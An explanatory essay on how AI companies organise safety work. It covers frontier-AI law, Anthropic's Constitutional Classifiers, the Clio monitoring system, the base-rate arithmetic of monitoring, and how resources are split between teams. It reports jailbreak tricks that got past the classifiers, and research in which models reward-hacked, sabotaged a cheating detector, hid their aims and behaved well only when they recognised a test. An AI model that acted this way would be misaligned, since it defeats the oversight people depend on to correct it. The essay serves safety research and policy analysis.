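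Anthropic's argument is persuasive if its presence at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. The company is not a neutral judge of that, because it earns money by staying there. Its Risk Reports may help outsiders judge for themselves. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use them to signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. A company that publishes such a warning and then releases its next model will at least have to explain the release.

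Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports on a later safety index from the Future of Life Institute, whose seven outside reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Several of them are known for their concern about advanced AI, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents clearly show the changes to those two companies' promises.

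### The law on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Since January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the state does not approve models before release, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

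A company can comply with SB 53 through one document and make its best-known promises in another. OpenAI complies through its Frontier Governance Framework and keeps its own, sometimes stricter, rules in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles its legal duties separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could therefore break a voluntary promise without breaking the law.

OpenAI's legal framework sets a far lower threshold for catastrophe than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. The legal framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. A cyberattack on a few hospitals could therefore count under the legal framework but not under the Preparedness Framework.

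The EU's AI Act places similar requirements on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The systemic risks include harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, leaving it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's legal framework covers persuasion again, but the company still thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests beforehand, so in practice the work falls to trust and safety staff.

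If a general-purpose model poses a serious systemic risk, the European Commission can also order its developer to restrict it, or to withdraw or recall it from the European market. SB 53 does not give California this power.

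## Techniques both teams use, and where the overlap ends

OpenAI contained Astra's hacking skills largely with tools that trust and safety staff already used. Techniques have also moved from alignment research to trust and safety, the best-known being training on human ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach an AI system goals that nobody could write as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, asked which looked more like a backflip, and trained a reward model on the answers. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip.

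Companies adopted training on human comparisons for everyday safety because a good refusal, like a good backflip, is hard to define. A rater can tell which of two replies to Mark, the man looking for his former girlfriend's gym, is better without defining stalking. The method has the same weakness in safety work, since a model can learn to please its raters, as probably happened with the flattering GPT-4o update.

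OpenAI first used "deliberative alignment" for everyday safety. In 2024 it trained models to reason about the text of its content rules before answering, so that they would refuse the right requests. A year later it used the same method to train models on rules against deceiving people.

Some researchers have worked on both sides too. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the backflip paper, also co-wrote both main papers on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic built to stop people getting help with weapons of mass destruction.

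### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a filter from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each rule. Software translates and rephrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

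Trust and safety teams follow most of the same process, going from a written policy to labelled examples to a classifier, but they can draw their examples from plenty of real scams. Few people ask for help with nerve agents, so Anthropic uses a model to generate those requests.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. Such a strategy is especially dangerous because an amateur weapon-maker needs many correct answers and can't check them. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours trying to get ten questions answered, but nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

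The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a more practical version. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 per cent without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

Attackers later found ways around this design. Some scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use code words in its answers, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients. Both tricks worked because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together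 with the prompt. This more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but it needed 50 per cent more computing power than the pair.

They recovered the cost with a method from interpretability research. A linear probe multiplies the model's activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

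final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attacks | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

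The cost saving is large and easy to measure. It is less certain that adding the probe improved protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the system in the last row. At the rate in the row above, they would have expected to find 1.7, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. None of these testers found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

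Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 per cent. The version of the old design in the table refused only 0.073 per cent, so the drop from that version is about a third.

Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic would send queries on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. At launch the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, including questions about lab results and homework. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that the company had rewritten the constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85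 per cent fewer biology queries went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Moderating harassment this way would block legitimate requests from crime novelists, but Anthropic accepts these errors in biology because one missed request could be catastrophic. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but gives no rate. Outsiders can therefore see how much less often the filter blocks harmless requests, but they can't tell whether it also became easier to get past.

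A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month period when contractors used its models without the biology classifiers.

When the filter does work, its alerts can lead to ordinary enforcement. In May 2026, a user linked to a military research institute asked Claude for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and a biology classifier flagged the request. Claude refused, and the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs. Anthropic banned offending accounts, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

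Sharma and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could also rewrite the constitution to cover threats from a misaligned model. The training method would stay the same, but someone would have to describe misaligned behaviour well enough for a model to write examples of it, which is harder than listing restricted chemicals.

### Clio and the search for unlisted problems

Classifiers look for harms that somebody has already written down. Anthropic built Clio, a system for summarising private conversations in bulk, partly to find harms nobody has listed. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Clio*. A model notes the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar topics, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing" and work down to mass-produced text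 for search engines. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category.

Researchers used it to learn what people do with Claude. In a sample of a million conversations, more than 10 per cent were about developing web and mobile applications. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

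Anthropic's trust and safety team used the same system, Clio, to find abuse that was invisible in any single conversation. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on one topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but the accounts belonged to a spam network, which Anthropic removed. Staff review suspicious groups before acting on them, because Clio's groupings are too rough to justify automatic bans.

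Clio can also check classifiers. Anthropic had a model rate how worrying conversations were, then looked for groups in which the ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The recruiter who says OpenAI closed an account over the CVs of professional security testers described a case that involved both CVs and security. The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

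The two uses have different privacy rules. For research, Anthropic discards groups with too few users, and a model deletes any summary that contains private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns both protections off, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Even the research version may leak private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting it from the summaries.

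Alignment researchers could use a system like Clio to group conversations by what the model did rather than by what the user wanted. Anthropic did something close to this in October 2024, when it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude operated a computer, a new ability whose risks the company could not fully predict. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it needs many similar conversations to form a group. If a model tried only once to copy itself outside the company, there would be no similar conversations for Clio to group with that attempt.

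### The arithmetic of false alarms

Rare events are also a problem for classifiers, because even a low error rate on harmless conversations can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a company screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, producing 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 50 is real, even though the classifier is right about more than 99 per cent of all conversations.

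The company then adds a second check, which keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, the second check cuts review time from about 850 hours to 31, but the company misses 14 or 15 harmful conversations instead of five.

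The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (h × c) ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

Here h is the share of conversations that are harmful, c the share of those the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. When h is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on f. Halving f in the example would nearly double that share, while catching all 100 harmful conversations instead of 95 would barely change it.

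The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second copy of the same classifier would repeat nearly every false alarm. The probe is useful to Anthropic partly for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that it agreed less with a separate classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. On real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent. Out of a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 sent on and 500 refused. If 100 of the million were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes.

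The same calculation applies when a company monitors its own AI agents for misaligned behaviour, because the formula doesn't depend on whether a person or a model causes the harm. Serious sabotage by a model is probably rarer than abuse by users. If it accounted for ten actions in a million, the first check would produce nine or ten true alarms and the same 5,000 false ones. After the second check, about one alarm in 13 would be real.

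This matters for OpenAI's new alarm procedure, which gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause work. Staff could tolerate a few false alarms a week, but with hundreds they would either keep stopping work or get into the habit of dismissing alarms.

Misalignment adds two difficulties. First, researchers have to estimate the catch rate mostly from planted faults. Second, a model may need to get past the monitor only once to copy its weights, while a filter has many chances to stop a person who wants to build a weapon, because that person needs many answers.

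### A cheating model that behaved well in chat

Companies would depend less on monitoring if ordinary safety training also gave models good aims. Anthropic tested this in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that had finished only its main training run and taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through invented documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew it could cheat. One trick was to end the program before any test could fail, so that the scoring software recorded a success.

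The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with malicious people and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked about its goals, about half the time it planned in its private reasoning to hide its real aims behind a friendly answer. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time.

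Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training with chat-style prompts, much like the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where it worked with tools and code, so someone who ran only the chat-style tests would have thought the training had worked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked. The first was to prevent the model from cheating, for example by closing the loopholes. The second was to make safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With this prompt, the model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

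The third remedy sounds perverse because it gives the model permission to cheat. A model learns from ordinary text that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too, so when it learns to cheat, it takes on those other traits as well. Permission seems to prevent this, much as a boxer learns to hit people without becoming violent outside the ring because hitting is allowed in a match.

Anthropic supplied the tricks and chose tasks that made them easy to use, so the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a commercial model would sabotage anything. The experiment is better evidence about safety training, because it shows that chat-style training can hide a problem without fixing it.

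### How far the remedies hold

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the central experiment on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Only the models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated. Another outside replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

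Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find loopholes. The model then expressed this view and defended it when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. A model's stated view of cheating is evidently a poor guide to what it will learn from cheating.

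Other remedies may leave the fault in place in situations that standard tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o models on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and 20 per cent insecure code. These models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under normal conditions and 22.3 per cent when the instructions asked for answers formatted like code.

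Safety training after the bad data worked better. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent on ordinary questions and about 0.4 per cent with the code format. A company with hundreds of millions of users might still notice rates this low.

They also found that inoculation prompts can become triggers themselves. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the same format as the training data. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so, except when the test included the inoculation prompt, which made them do it nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could trigger the behaviour in some of them.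 Anthropic's use of inoculation differs from most of these experiments because its models learn from answers they generate themselves and write out their reasoning. Each of these differences reduced the problem when Dubiński and colleagues tested them, but neither removed it.

The evidence for varied safety training is stronger. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that used simulated tools, in which an ordinary request could lead to harm if the agent was careless. The researchers trained models to be safe in these tasks, then to be more helpful. The models kept 84 per cent of their safety gains, although the researchers had expected the helpfulness training to undo much of them.

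Safety that a model learns in agent tasks can last, but it is less clear whether it spreads to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which models imitated either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The models learned both equally easily on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. A plausible reason is that safe conduct depends on the task. Deleting old files may be right in one job and disastrous in another, so a company can't cover every case by adding a few more examples.

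### Training against scheming

If chat training doesn't carry over to agents' behaviour, a company can train directly against the behaviour it fears. Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this with scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They measured covert actions, a broader and more testable category that includes quietly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test.

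OpenAI wrote a set of principles against covert actions and trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about them before acting. In 26 evaluations that were very different from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The starting figures come from tests designed to tempt the models, so they don't describe everyday use. Still, o3 was already on sale with OpenAI's usual safety training, which had not prevented the behaviour.

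The fall in covert actions is hard to interpret because the models often recognised that they were in a test, and said so in their written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed signs of this recognition from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models that behaved well because they thought someone was checking. The training also failed to fully remove covert actions from models that the researchers had first trained to pursue a hidden goal.

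Trust and safety staff can partly get around this problem by looking at real conversations. After they change how a model answers suicidal users, they can check whether its answers improved in actual use, regardless of whether it recognized the test. Alignment researchers can also look at real use, but a model that acts covertly may avoid leaving the evidence they need.

### The case for shared causes

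Some of this research also supports the opposite view, that everyday harms and misalignment have common causes. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained only to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The medical advice is a concern for trust and safety. When Dubiński and colleagues asked one of their models about gender roles, it gave a sexist answer that an AI ethics researcher would record as bias. So one fault in the training data can cause harms in all three areas of safety work.

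*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations before and after narrow harmful training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test questions, which is consistent with a single internal shift affecting both. But the resulting misalignment was stronger on some questions than on others.

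If the two teams' problems share causes, a company can help both teams by removing some of those causes once. For example, loopholes in training tasks can teach a model to write code that passes tests without working. Customers don't want that code, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that a model that learns to write it may pick up worse habits. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a developer that made 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks while its model was learning from them. Some tasks had revealed the answers, for instance in a code project's saved history.

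Xiaomi borrowed from red-teaming for the same purpose. Its report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that searched the training tasks for ways to cheat. The company repaired the tasks until the agent found no more. That is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how good the agent is. Avalon's developer found reference solutions in a publicly available MiMo coding environment, although Xiaomi's agent may not have checked that environment.

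However, fixing one bad behaviour doesn't necessarily fix others with the same cause. Anthropic's chat-style training corrected bad behaviour in chat, but the sabotage remained. One reason, according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), is that current safety training concentrates on short exchanges and does little to shape what a model does over a long task. Fixing the training tasks also won't stop harms that have no cause inside the model, such as when someone uses a polite payment reminder to commit fraud.

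*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the strongest evidence against using everyday safety scores as a stand-in for alignment. The study trained models on several datasets of agents at work, some containing harmful actions and some not. All the models then did worse, by similar amounts, on standard tests of hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness. But some were clearly more misaligned than others in agent tasks, and a company that ran only the standard tests could not have told which.

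## Competition for staff, computing power and management attention

A company can't rely on its everyday safety tests to reveal misalignment, so it has to fund both alignment research and trust-and-safety work, which may then compete for the same people and chips. Critics of existential-risk research usually fear that it takes resources from the staff who protect today's users. Economic theory suggests that trust-and-safety work could just as easily take resources from existential-risk research, because urgent work with countable results tends to crowd out work whose results are uncertain and years away.

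### Forty hours and two tasks

An employee might split a 40-hour week between clearing a backlog of flagged accounts and studying how a future model might deceive its supervisors. Her manager can count the accounts she clears but can't tell, even after a year, whether her research on deception will ever be useful. If the company pays a bonus for each account she clears, and she cares only about her pay, she will spend all 40 hours on accounts.

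Two economists, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do about this. They begin with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Opponents of such schemes fear that teachers will drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the simplest version of the model, the employer pays:

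wage = fixed pay + a₁ × (measured result of task 1) + a₂ × (measured result of task 2)

Each measured result is the employee's effort on the task plus random error. An hour on either task tires her equally. She therefore divides her time between them only if an extra hour earns the same on each, which requires a₁ to equal a₂. If nobody can measure the second task, the employer has no result to pay for, and a₂ is zero. To get any work on the second task, the employer has to set a₁ to zero as well and pay a fixed salary.

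Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly, so an employee on a salary still works. Up to that amount, she doesn't mind how she splits her hours and will follow her manager's wishes. They prove that a salary is the best linear contract whenever the employer gets nothing of value without the unmeasured task.

To illustrate how large the effect can be, suppose the value of the employee's week is the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours she spends on the other.

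| Arrangement | Hours on accounts | Hours on deception | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for each account | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Same bonus, with 10 hours reserved for deception | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Salary, and the manager asks for an even split | 20 | 20 | 400 |

Reserving a quarter of her time recovers three-quarters of the best possible value. The multiplication makes both tasks essential, which is an extreme assumption. If the company could do fairly well without any study of deception, the bonus might be worthwhile even though it leads her to neglect that work.

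An employer can also restrict the competing work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions should be tightest in jobs where performance is hardest to measure. The employer can instead split the tasks between two people. In their model, one person should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other all those that are easiest. The employer can then tie the second person's pay strongly to results without distracting the first. This is an economic case for giving long-term research its own team.

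### How well the model fits AI companies

Trust and safety work and alignment research each include some tasks that are easy to measure and some that aren't. Trust and safety staff can count bans, but not the people they protected. Alignment researchers can score a model's flattery with a half-hour test, but they have no such test for how it will behave once it is far more capable than they are. Product teams have better measures than either group, including revenue, users and launch dates. If the model of measured and unmeasured tasks is right, both kinds of safety work should lose resources to product teams before they lose them to each other.

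According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff in the spring of 2026 were producing tasks for reinforcement learning faster than the review system could vet them. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. New tasks are easy to count, but finding out whether a task teaches a model to cheat takes careful checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem in factories that pay workers by the piece and get more output of worse quality.

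In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and asked the people who had built them to spend the time on testing and repairs. The company found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks it was using. The freeze resembles the restrictions in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because staff who couldn't add new tasks gave up nothing by repairing old ones. But Anthropic doesn't say that it rewarded anyone for the number of tasks, so its incentives may not have caused the problem.

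The model fits less well where people care about the work itself. Many alignment researchers took their jobs because they fear a catastrophe, and a bonus for other work wouldn't persuade them to stop. But they still need computing power that other people allocate.

The two kinds of work can also help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if effort on one task makes the other easier, the employer should reward the measured task more, because the unmeasured one benefits too. Repairing the training tasks may be an example, because it improves the product and removes a possible cause of misalignment.

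Growth matters even more. In the 40-hour example, every hour for one task comes out of the other, but a company whose revenue doubles in a year can hire for both alignment research and trust-and-safety work. The number of alignment researchers might then rise even as their share of the staff falls. Whether that is a loss depends on what the researchers need to do. More of them can finish a particular study sooner, but if the company also trains more models, each model may get less scrutiny.

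Computing power is less flexible than hiring, because data centres take time to build and a chip that is training the next version of ChatGPT can't run an experiment at the same time. Trust and safety also uses chips to run classifiers on ordinary conversations. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers used enough computing power to compete seriously with research, but the later design uses so much less that this source of conflict may now be small.

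Executives' attention grows less than staff or computing power. A company that doubles in size still has one chief executive, and a lawsuit or a break-in can take up that person's whole week.

### Superalignment and the missing chips

In July 2023 OpenAI gave its hardest-to-measure work to a separate team with a reserved share of resources, roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend. The team, Superalignment, was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years by building an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then running it on a very large scale, which would require a great many chips.

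In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and said the team's work would be in addition to existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Some of the team's members came from elsewhere in the company, but the announcement doesn't identify their old teams, so a few may have left work on current products.

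OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was less than it sounded because the company's total use could grow. If it had secured 100 units, the promise came to 20, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI used 400 units in a later year, those five would be 1.25 per cent of the total. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not specifically to the Superalignment team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done outside Superalignment.

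Nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the promised 20 per cent. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said the promise could have meant either 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the computing power in the fourth.

About half a dozen such people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, but it had to give up its more ambitious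 ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or company shares. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. It could have replied that less than one of the four years had passed and that most of the computing power would come later, but that defence became much weaker once it had closed the team.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and Superalignment lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. If so, even Sutskever's support as chief scientist had not been enough. On either account, a public promise did not guarantee the team its computing power, because the executives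 who broke it faced no penalty.

The economic case for a separate team has a weakness. Splitting the tasks meant that the Superalignment researchers did not have to work on ChatGPT, but the executives above them were still responsible for both alignment research and ChatGPT, and they could measure ChatGPT's results in revenue.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theories about how to make much more powerful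 ones safe.

Researchers who get quick feedback find out sooner that they are wrong, which is a good argument for that shift. But a team studying systems that don't exist yet can't get quick feedback, so a company that insists on it will end up with the kind of alignment research that is easiest to measure.

OpenAI told the about 25 people remaining on the team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the work would become part of broader research efforts, and Engadget (2024) reported that John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead future safety efforts. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes contrasts this arrangement with keeping the researchers "cloistered", though he also thinks critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

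None of these accounts describes anyone moving to trust and safety, and Kahn's sources do not mention abuse detection competing for the chips. Leike blamed OpenAI's product work, which is a serious charge against the company but does not support the idea that the two kinds of safety work were competing.

Many of the researchers soon left OpenAI. Schulman joined Anthropic, where Leike already worked, in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Another Fortune article that month lists seven more safety researchers who had left (Fortune, 2024). One of them was Todor Markov, the applied safety researcher whom the Integrity Institute had interviewed alongside OpenAI's head of trust and safety. Because some of the researchers moved to Anthropic, these departures may not have reduced the total amount of alignment research. A former leader of Superalignment also spent some of his time at Anthropic preventing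 human misuse, through his work on Constitutional Classifiers.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the wider world were for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI closed the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work independently and publish more freely. Brundage wrote that the team's economic researchers would move under the new chief economist and that everyone else would join other teams. He was also helping to transfer some of the team's projects to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had created a month earlier.

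Mission Alignment existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Despite its name, it did not do alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI had disbanded the team by February 2026, and Achiam had left the company by August. Any projects that AGI Readiness had handed to Mission Alignment therefore lost their second team within about 16 months.

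Platformer doesn't name the teams that received the seven employees. One or two may have gone to trust and safety, but so few people could hardly have made a difference. Their new tasks are a greater worry than which teams they joined. Someone who used to think about OpenAI's mission all week may now do so only after finishing work for a launch, which would put them in the same position as the employee with the backlog of accounts.

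OpenAI closed or dispersed all three of these teams in less than two years. It reorganises often, so this need not reflect a plan to abandon long-term work. The known moves from these teams were to general research, economics and another long-term team, and no manager or document links any of the closures to an expansion of trust and safety. The closures are much better evidence that long-term teams are fragile than that everyday safety work displaces them.

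### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also moved researchers from pretraining (the main training run) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The security team directed this company-wide effort because it had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

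Anthropic disclosed the temporary transfer on 31 August, a month after it reported that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. It had begun the effort months before that report. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

The numbers were large for a company of Anthropic's size. Earlier in the year, Glass.ai had found only 119 full-time safety staff there. But the 150 engineers don't belong in the same count, because reliability work mostly keeps a service running, and much security work protects the company from theft. Neither is trust-and-safety work or alignment research, although both of those benefit if nobody can steal or tamper with the models.

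Anthropic doesn't say whether any alignment researchers had to put their projects aside. The researchers it mentions came from work that makes models more capable, so in this emergency, at least, one kind of safety work does not seem to have taken staff from another. Executives may also have found the decision easier because a serious theft would have hurt the business.

In terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, Anthropic removed the most tempting competing task by pausing new features, and its exit criteria gave managers a way to measure security work. Criteria like these suit some jobs better than others. An engineer can demonstrate that a computing cluster blocks outgoing traffic by default, but it would be much harder to write an exit criterion for understanding why a model ignored signs that its target was real.

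Companies can also try to reserve attention by announcing goals in advance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and warns that many of them will need large efforts across the company. It lists safeguards and alignment separately, which should help readers notice if one falls behind. Superalignment also had a public goal, but one with a date and a clear test would be harder to reinterpret than "20% of the compute".

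### Cuts to trust and safety at social media companies

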